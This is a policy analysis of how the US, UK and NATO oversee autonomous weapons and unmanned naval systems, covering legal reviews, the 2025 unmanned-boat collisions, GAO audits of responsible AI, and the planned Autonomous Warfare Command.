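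The Pentagon is planning a command that will buy and field unmanned systems in large numbers. A memo dated 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The current directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing, testing and legally reviewing these weapons. If the new command gets similar powers to buy weapons, the directive should name its commander too. Otherwise the services and the command could each assume that the other had done the review.

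### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone equipment exempts passive sensors from extensive legal review, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. If that is right, the memo drew the clearest official line between sensors and weapons in 2026. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which appears to be The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the Pentagon's announcement, lists faster legal reviews for weapons but not the exemption for sensors, so the evidence for the exemption is ExecutiveGov's summary.

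The corrected copy, dated 5 November, does not seem to have changed this. Vincent reports that it drops references to a deputy general counsel and sends completed reviews through the legal adviser of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, but he describes no edits concerning passive sensors.

Exempting passive sensors from legal review makes sense, as long as they are still tested. Using a microphone to listen for drones breaks no law, and an army that waits months for a lawyer to confirm this leaves its soldiers without warning. The army does need to test how often the microphone mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile drone, in the season and place where crews will use it. Ukraine's acoustic software, for example, performed worse in spring than in winter, which a legal review would not have revealed.

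The memo also requires reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, and to explain any refusal in writing. Officials should justify leaving a base undefended, but a reviewer who must sign an explanation for each refusal has a reason to approve when the evidence is thin. Requiring a short record of the known error rate with every approval would offset this incentive and add little work.

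### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the new directive to cover software explicitly. CSIS would define an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The agent could be built into a munition or be a program that commands one. CSIS argues that this follows the logic of the existing definition, which depends on what the human does rather than what the weapon is made of.

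CSIS also expects the change to cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", a much wider category than its own definition. The definition covers software that attacks unless vetoed, but not software that proposes attacks and waits for approval. The current directive already covers the first kind if officials treat the software and the weapon as one system. The wider wording would also cover the second kind, and probably the boat following the submarine, since the boat's tracking can lead to a kill.

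There are good reasons for the weapons rules to cover at least the targeting software. Separate reviews of a missile and a program can miss faults in the combination. The software may also direct a whole fleet, so one error can repeat in every attack until somebody finds it, whereas a faulty torpedo usually spoils only one attack. CSIS wants the Pentagon to start experimenting with autonomy now and to evaluate it systematically to find where it fails.

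A July 2026 article in Just Security argues that the directive needs clearer definitions more than a new structure, starting with "specific target group". In its example, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

The problem would be worse at sea. If an officer approves an attack on five boats that then scatter at 20 knots, each could be up to 6.7 nautical miles away after 20 minutes. The software would have to search about 140 square nautical miles, which might contain dozens of fishing boats. A useful rule would end the officer's approval when the software loses continuous track of the boats. Picking them out of the traffic again is a new selection, and a person should confirm it.

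Just Security also calls for the update to specify where AI agents that plan operations belong, and it accepts that autonomy may come to reside in a network rather than in any single weapon. It therefore agrees with CSIS more than its call for modest edits suggests, and the two differ mainly over how much to rewrite.

The biggest problem with the widest version of CSIS's proposal is the workload. CSIS counts around 400 types of drone in Ukraine's forces. If an army with that many types changed the software on each one four times a year, and each review took one lawyer ten working days, the reviews would take 16,000 working days a year, which is full-time work for about 73 lawyers. Sensors and command software would add more. An overloaded office would probably either delay useful equipment or approve everything with little scrutiny. Some of the delayed software might prevent mistakes. For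 example, targeting experts have suggested automatically checking proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to examine.

A workable compromise would be to review the connections between sensors and weapons instead of individual devices. A boat that reports suspicious vessels to a coastguard would need no weapons review until a navy first used its tracks to aim weapons. A software change that reduced what a person must do before firing would also require a review. The reviewers would ask how often the tracks are wrong, how old a track may be when somebody fires on it, and whether the crew has any independent evidence. One review could cover every boat with the same sensors and software.

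Reviewing each pairing of sensor and weapon would be harder in a network like Ukraine's Delta, where many sensors can send tracks to many weapons. With 100 types of sensor and 20 types of weapon, there are 2,000 possible pairs, too many to review one at a time. The network would instead need a common standard that every track must meet before it reaches a weapon.

### British and NATO policy

The United Kingdom has ratified the first Additional Protocol, so Article 36 binds it directly. Its defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. Like the American phrase about appropriate human judgment, this wording does not require a person to approve each attack, although it sounds stricter. People could provide the required involvement partly through design, testing and the limits they set before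 launch.

Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt one in 2023, but the government declined. A broad principle is harder to evade by arguing over categories, and it can cover tracking errors as well as faulty weapons. But the American directive makes it easier to tell who must approve what. For a navy about to connect its first sensor boat to a missile, the American approach is probably more useful, provided its exclusion of unarmed platforms is removed.

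NATO has no equivalent of the directive. Its 2021 AI strategy commits members to six principles, including lawfulness, traceability and the ability to disengage a system that behaves unexpectedly. The principles apply to AI in general, so they cover sensing software that American weapons rules leave out, but NATO relies on its members to apply them. It also leaves legal reviews of weapons to them. The United States and Turkey are the only members that have not joined the first Additional Protocol.

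This can leave a shared system without a reviewer. In 2025 NATO bought its own version of Maven Smart System for its military headquarters. Article 36 binds states, not alliances, and a member might reasonably regard the software as NATO's responsibility. If a Norwegian sensor supplies a track, NATO's software ranks it and an American ship fires, Norway and the United States could each complete their own reviews without anyone testing the connection between the sensor and the ship. NATO could ask one member to lead the review of each such connection and share the results.

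### The UN talks after November 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its review conference in November 2026 could have ordered negotiations on a binding treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats from the 128 member states could not agree to do so.

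A group of government experts was given two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the decision a missed opportunity. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

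The CCW works by consensus, so a large majority is not enough to adopt binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Russia's procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). Ukraine was among the countries that supported or could accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though its industry is rushing to build autonomous weapons.

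Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then agree on stronger rules without Russia's consent. But the United States, Russia and Israel have stayed out of both treaties, and might well stay out of this one.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Such a treaty would affect software that attacks unless a person vetoes it. It would probably not cover an unarmed boat that tracks a target and sends the track to a human crew, because the crew selects the target. So even a strong agreement in 2028 would leave each government to decide who checks the track before the crew fires.

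## Auditors, Congress and the US Navy's unmanned fleet

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms, so the safety and reliability of a sensor boat depend mostly on the offices that buy and test it and on Congress, which funds it. The public sees little of that testing, but the press revealed two accidents that happened in the summer of 2025.

### Two accidents in 2025

In July 2025, an unmanned boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. The moving boat hit a wave before it rode up over the other, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had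 built the boats.

A few weeks earlier, a crewed support boat was towing a BlackSea boat in a separate test when the BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external software that controlled them. Neither supplier is likely to find such a fault alone, because each product can work when tested separately.

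People were watching the July test, but a person has little time to stop a fast boat. At 35 knots, a boat covers 18 metres a second. If a safety operator takes five seconds to notice that the boat ahead has stopped, and the stop command takes two more to work, the moving boat will have travelled about 125 metres. Software that keeps each boat in the test a fixed distance from the others could react sooner. A boat under tow also needs a switch that cuts its engine regardless of what the software does.

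Nobody appears to have published an investigation of either accident. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause, so the public explanation depends on one anonymous source.

The clearest known consequence of the collision was that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The pause suggests that officials suspected the software but does not prove it was at fault, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety. The Navy office that bought the boats also came under review. Its chief, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, had been removed about two months earlier, after the Navy's inspector general upheld a complaint against him, so his removal probably had nothing to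 do with the collision.

In other tests under the same effort to buy drones, software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Failing to identify targets is a more serious fault than hull damage in a boat meant for surveillance.

Within a year, BlackSea's GARC was used in the Cameroon exercise and Saronic's Corsair in the Iran war. The companies may well have fixed the faults by then, but there is no public record of what they changed or who checked it.

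### What Congress can require

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets rules for the Pentagon and approves its spending plans. The act can bar the Pentagon from buying something until it passes a test, and the act for fiscal year 2021 did this for the Navy's planned medium and large unmanned vessels. Before a programme could win approval for full-scale development, engineers had to run the vessel's engine and electrical system on land for 720 hours without maintenance.

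That rule addressed a real weakness of crewless ships, but one successful 720-hour run is limited evidence of reliability. An engine that breaks down at random every 720 hours on average has a 37% chance of passing. One that breaks down every 240 hours on average has a 5% chance, so a pass mainly rules out engines that fail about every ten days or more often. An engine test also cannot show whether a ship's software can tell a fishing boat from an attack craft. Congress could write a similar rule for tracking software, setting a maximum error rate on recordings that the developer has never seen.

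In the 2021 act, Congress also told the Navy to make one of its existing programme executives responsible for acquiring autonomous technology. The job went to the office that also ran the Navy's new frigates and littoral combat ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) advised lawmakers to let the Navy choose someone whose authority matched the job. Congress repealed the clause in the 2026 act, according to GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026).

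Committees often ask for audits in the reports that accompany a bill. A House report on the 2022 act led GAO to audit the Navy's unmanned systems, and a Senate report on the 2025 act led it to audit military AI.

Lawmakers can also withhold money until the Pentagon delivers something they require. Section 216 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's draft of the 2027 act, would limit spending on containerised test instruments until the Pentagon reports on a common design for the instruments that test unmanned vessels. Common instruments would make it easier to compare boats from different makers. If the report is late, the limit could delay the tests that lawmakers want.

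The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft bill by 18 votes to 9 on 11 June 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The draft would require a Pentagon review process for autonomous weapons and AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The House version would order updates to the existing policy on autonomous weapons. The House and Senate committees had sent their bills to the full chambers by 15 June, and the chambers then had to agree on a single text.

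### Why the Navy was slow

GAO's audit of the Navy examined why unmanned systems had taken so long to reach the fleet. Between January 2023 and March 2025, auditors interviewed more than 200 officials, visited the warfare centres and squadrons that do most of the testing at sea, and studied how the Navy sets requirements, budgets for systems and buys them. GAO delivered a classified report on 31 March 2025 and published a short version, without the classified details about the Navy's plans and systems, on 15 June 2026. The audit ended before the summer's accidents.

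The first finding was that leadership turnover and shifting priorities had delayed changes to how the Navy organised its unmanned systems. Senior officers had known for over a decade that it needed a different organisation for them.

GAO also found that the Navy still organised its purchases around ships, submarines and aircraft. Unmanned boats therefore competed with crewed warships for money and usually lost. No programme was clearly responsible for the sensors and control software that every unmanned system needs, because each considered only its own platform.

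The way the Navy set requirements caused further delay. It fixed the requirements for its largest unmanned surface and underwater vessels at the start, then spent years building to a specification that was going out of date. GAO prefers the approach of leading companies, which build a version, test it with users and revise the requirements.

GAO recommended that the Navy manage unmanned systems as one portfolio, plan for this step-by-step development, and define who is responsible for what. The Navy agreed orally in March 2025 but sent no formal letter. When GAO published the audit in June 2026, it still listed all three recommendations as open, though it acknowledged that the Navy had taken some steps. Progress had been slow, since in 2022 GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* had already called for a single portfolio and criteria for evaluating prototypes.

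An audit of this kind pushes the Navy to move faster. Step-by-step development can help oversight by exposing faults early, because sailors use each version before the Navy buys hundreds. It can also weaken oversight, because testers need a fixed standard to declare that a boat has failed, and a programme that revises its requirements after each trial can lower them to fit the result. The Navy could avoid this by fixing a few safety limits in advance, such as how often the software may mislabel a civilian vessel, while letting speed, range and equipment change between versions.

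### A new office, reorganised after eight months

In December 2025 the Navy created a single office to buy robotic and autonomous systems. It was meant to consolidate 47 programmes, according to Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). The Maritime Executive reports about 200 projects from 25 offices. Both counts could be right if many programmes contain several projects. Rebecca Gassler, an engineer who had worked on the Navy's secretive Project Overmatch, took charge of the new office.

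In August 2026 the Navy removed her after eight months in the job and replaced her with Christopher Miller, who already led its purchases of surface warships, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Shakes Up its Unmanned-Systems Office Once Again*. Miller also became a portfolio manager who reports directly to William Toti, the official acting as the Navy's under secretary. Toti promised "clear accountability, faster decisions, and a relentless focus on the warfighter."

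The change shortens the chain between the person buying the boats and the Navy's civilian leaders, but it fits poorly with GAO's findings. GAO had blamed frequent changes of leadership, and the Navy has now made another. GAO had also found that unmanned systems lose funding to crewed ships, and Miller now represents both. He may balance them well because he can see both budgets. But if he favours destroyers, no senior buyer will have the sole job of arguing for the unmanned boats.

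Between 2015 and 2018, the Navy had two offices that covered all types of unmanned systems, but it closed both within a few years of opening them.

### Buying a medium vessel from a marketplace

The new office's most visible project is the medium unmanned surface vessel, an oceangoing ship roughly in the class of Seahawk, which deployed with a carrier group in 2026. The Navy has changed its plans for the type several times and now uses a "marketplace", in which companies develop vessels at their own expense and the Navy buys those that work. It admitted only seven firms.

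The marketplace protects taxpayers from paying for years of development that produce nothing, but it can also leave the Navy knowing less about what it buys. When the Navy pays for development, it can demand test results as the work goes along. A company that builds with its own money decides what to test and may regard its failures as trade secrets. The Navy's best chance to find a fault is then its own trial before it pays, so that trial needs to be long and to include crowded water, bad weather and lost communications. The Navy should also require companies to release earlier test data, including failed runs, as a condition of sale.

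Saildrone and Blue Water Autonomy have sued over their exclusion, claiming that it was arbitrary and that the Navy broke its own rules for the programme. Task Force 59 relied on Saildrone's boats, but that does not show that the company can build a larger ship, and the Navy may have had good reasons to exclude it.

Lawsuits like these provide oversight that Congress does not have to organise. A losing bidder has money at stake and understands the technology, and a court can make the Navy explain its choice. But the court will consider whether the Navy treated the bidders lawfully, which has little to do with whether the chosen vessels will avoid a fishing boat at night.

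### Ten projects out of 378

On 14 October 2026, GAO published its audit of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to keeping AI lawful and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Auditors surveyed ten of the Pentagon's component organisations about one selected project each. Some of the projects process surveillance data or automatically identify targets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

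Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Careful teams look for risks and find some, so this alone is little cause for alarm. The other four teams may have projects that are simple and harmless or at an early stage, or they may not have looked hard enough.

Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding. Monitoring matters more for software that classifies tracks, because its accuracy can fall when the season changes or an enemy adapts, as the Ukrainian developers of acoustic sensors found. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI.

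Ten projects are too few to support a percentage for the whole Pentagon. If GAO had drawn them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7% to 65%, or roughly 25 to 245 of the 378 projects. GAO didn't choose them at random, so even that wide range may be wrong. The survey does show that some projects had reached this point without the responsible official knowing about later monitoring. Such cases are probably not rare, unless GAO picked unusually troubled projects. If only 1% of projects had this problem, a random sample of ten would include three or more about once in 9,000 tries.

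The audit's staffing figures, which do not depend on a sample, show that the division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. If those three people split the 378 projects and did nothing else, each project would get less than two working days a year. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished in April 2026. The council where the services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four organisations told auditors that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period.

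The principles have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." In January 2026, Hegseth said the national-security risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment."

Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Military Times that Pentagon officials should treat responsible AI and operationally effective AI as the same thing, rather than choose between them. He is right about many faults, because software that mislabels boats is both dangerous and useless. But, as in Ukraine, a force can more easily overlook errors that harm only civilians.

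GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and act on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Eight days is too little time to judge its response, although officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. Because GAO cannot compel the Pentagon to act, it asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two earlier recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One is to specify which organisations handle collaboration on AI, and the other is to assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce.

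### One command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers to train, equip and buy that the Army, Navy and Air Force normally hold. Three months earlier he had put the Pentagon's unmanned systems under one portfolio manager, who also took over the Defense Innovation Unit and the counter-drone task force, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

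A planning team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to prepare the command. Its memo of 30 November told officials to discuss the new powers with Congress by 31 December and to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, Vincent reported.

Vincent writes that Congress must pass a law to authorise a new combatant command. National Law Review says that the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, but that the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The Space Command precedent makes National Law Review's account more convincing. The Senate would have to confirm the commander in either case.

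The Senate's draft of the 2027 act provides for a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the provision as permission to create the command, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes it as a mandate. The table shows how the work was divided in autumn 2026 and what the draft would give the new command, based on these accounts and DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

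| Job | Who had it in autumn 2026 | What the Senate draft would give the command |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Mostly the services, including Miller's office in the Navy | Its own budget line and limited buying powers |
| Testing during development | The Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems | Special powers to test and evaluate |
| Testing in realistic operations | A joint task force for autonomous warfare | Authority over operational tests |
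| Training | The services and the same task force | Joint training and doctrine |
| Use in war | Regional commands such as CENTCOM | Use through those other commands |

Under a fallback in the November memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already holds if Congress does not act. The command could then start on time. Lawmakers would still control its funding, but they would lose their best chance to attach conditions to its powers.

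### Should the buyer run the tests?

The case for one command starts with the confusion GAO found in the Navy. Representative Don Bacon told a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what." If one commander bought the boats, trained the crews and ran the trials, Congress would know whom to summon after a collision. The July 2025 collision involved two boatbuilders, outside software, a Navy buying office and a Pentagon innovation unit, and nobody has publicly accepted responsibility.

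However, each reorganisation makes it harder to establish who accepted a weak test result. Replicator, the programme that began buying thousands of drones in 2023, moved to a new group under Special Operations Command in 2025 and came under the portfolio manager in 2026. If the new command takes it over in 2027, the programme will have moved three times in about two years.

The more serious worry is that the command's leaders would judge tests whose results could slow them down. Project Agincourt measures success partly by how quickly new systems reach the troops, according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. Its leaders addressed this worry in advance, writing that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" and promising that evidence from competitions, exercises and combat would decide which systems to expand and which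 to cut.

Even honest test results can mislead a command that buys whichever system performs best in trials. Suppose 20 competing systems each succeed 70% of the time, and the command tries each one ten times. The chance that at least one system succeeds at least nine times is about 96%. The command would then buy a system that looks at least 90% reliable but is no better than the others. A second trial of the winner would usually expose this, but a command in a hurry has little reason to run one.

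Combat is also an unreliable test of whether a boat tracked the right vessel, because there may be no check afterward, or headquarters may ignore the results, as the Air Force did with its truck counts in Laos. It does quickly show whether a boat survives jamming, which is hard to imitate on a range.

Congress has dealt with this conflict of interest before. In 1983 it created a director of operational test and evaluation, who does not work for any of the programmes and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapons programme generally cannot enter full production until the director has reported on it. Cheap boats that the Navy buys in small batches may never qualify as a major programme. In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the director's office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

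A single command could keep its advantages without judging its own work. Congress could let the command handle buying, training and development tests, but give the final trial to testers whose careers do not depend on its commander. They would repeat the trials of winning systems and report the results to Congress and the commander at the same time. This would add some weeks per system, a modest delay for a boat that may stay in service for years. In wartime the defence secretary could waive the trial, provided he signed the waiver himself and told Congress which tests he had skipped.

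Congress should also require prompt reports of serious testing accidents, followed by the cause once investigators know it. Lawmakers could then compare faults across makers' boats without waiting for an anonymous official to describe them to a reporter.
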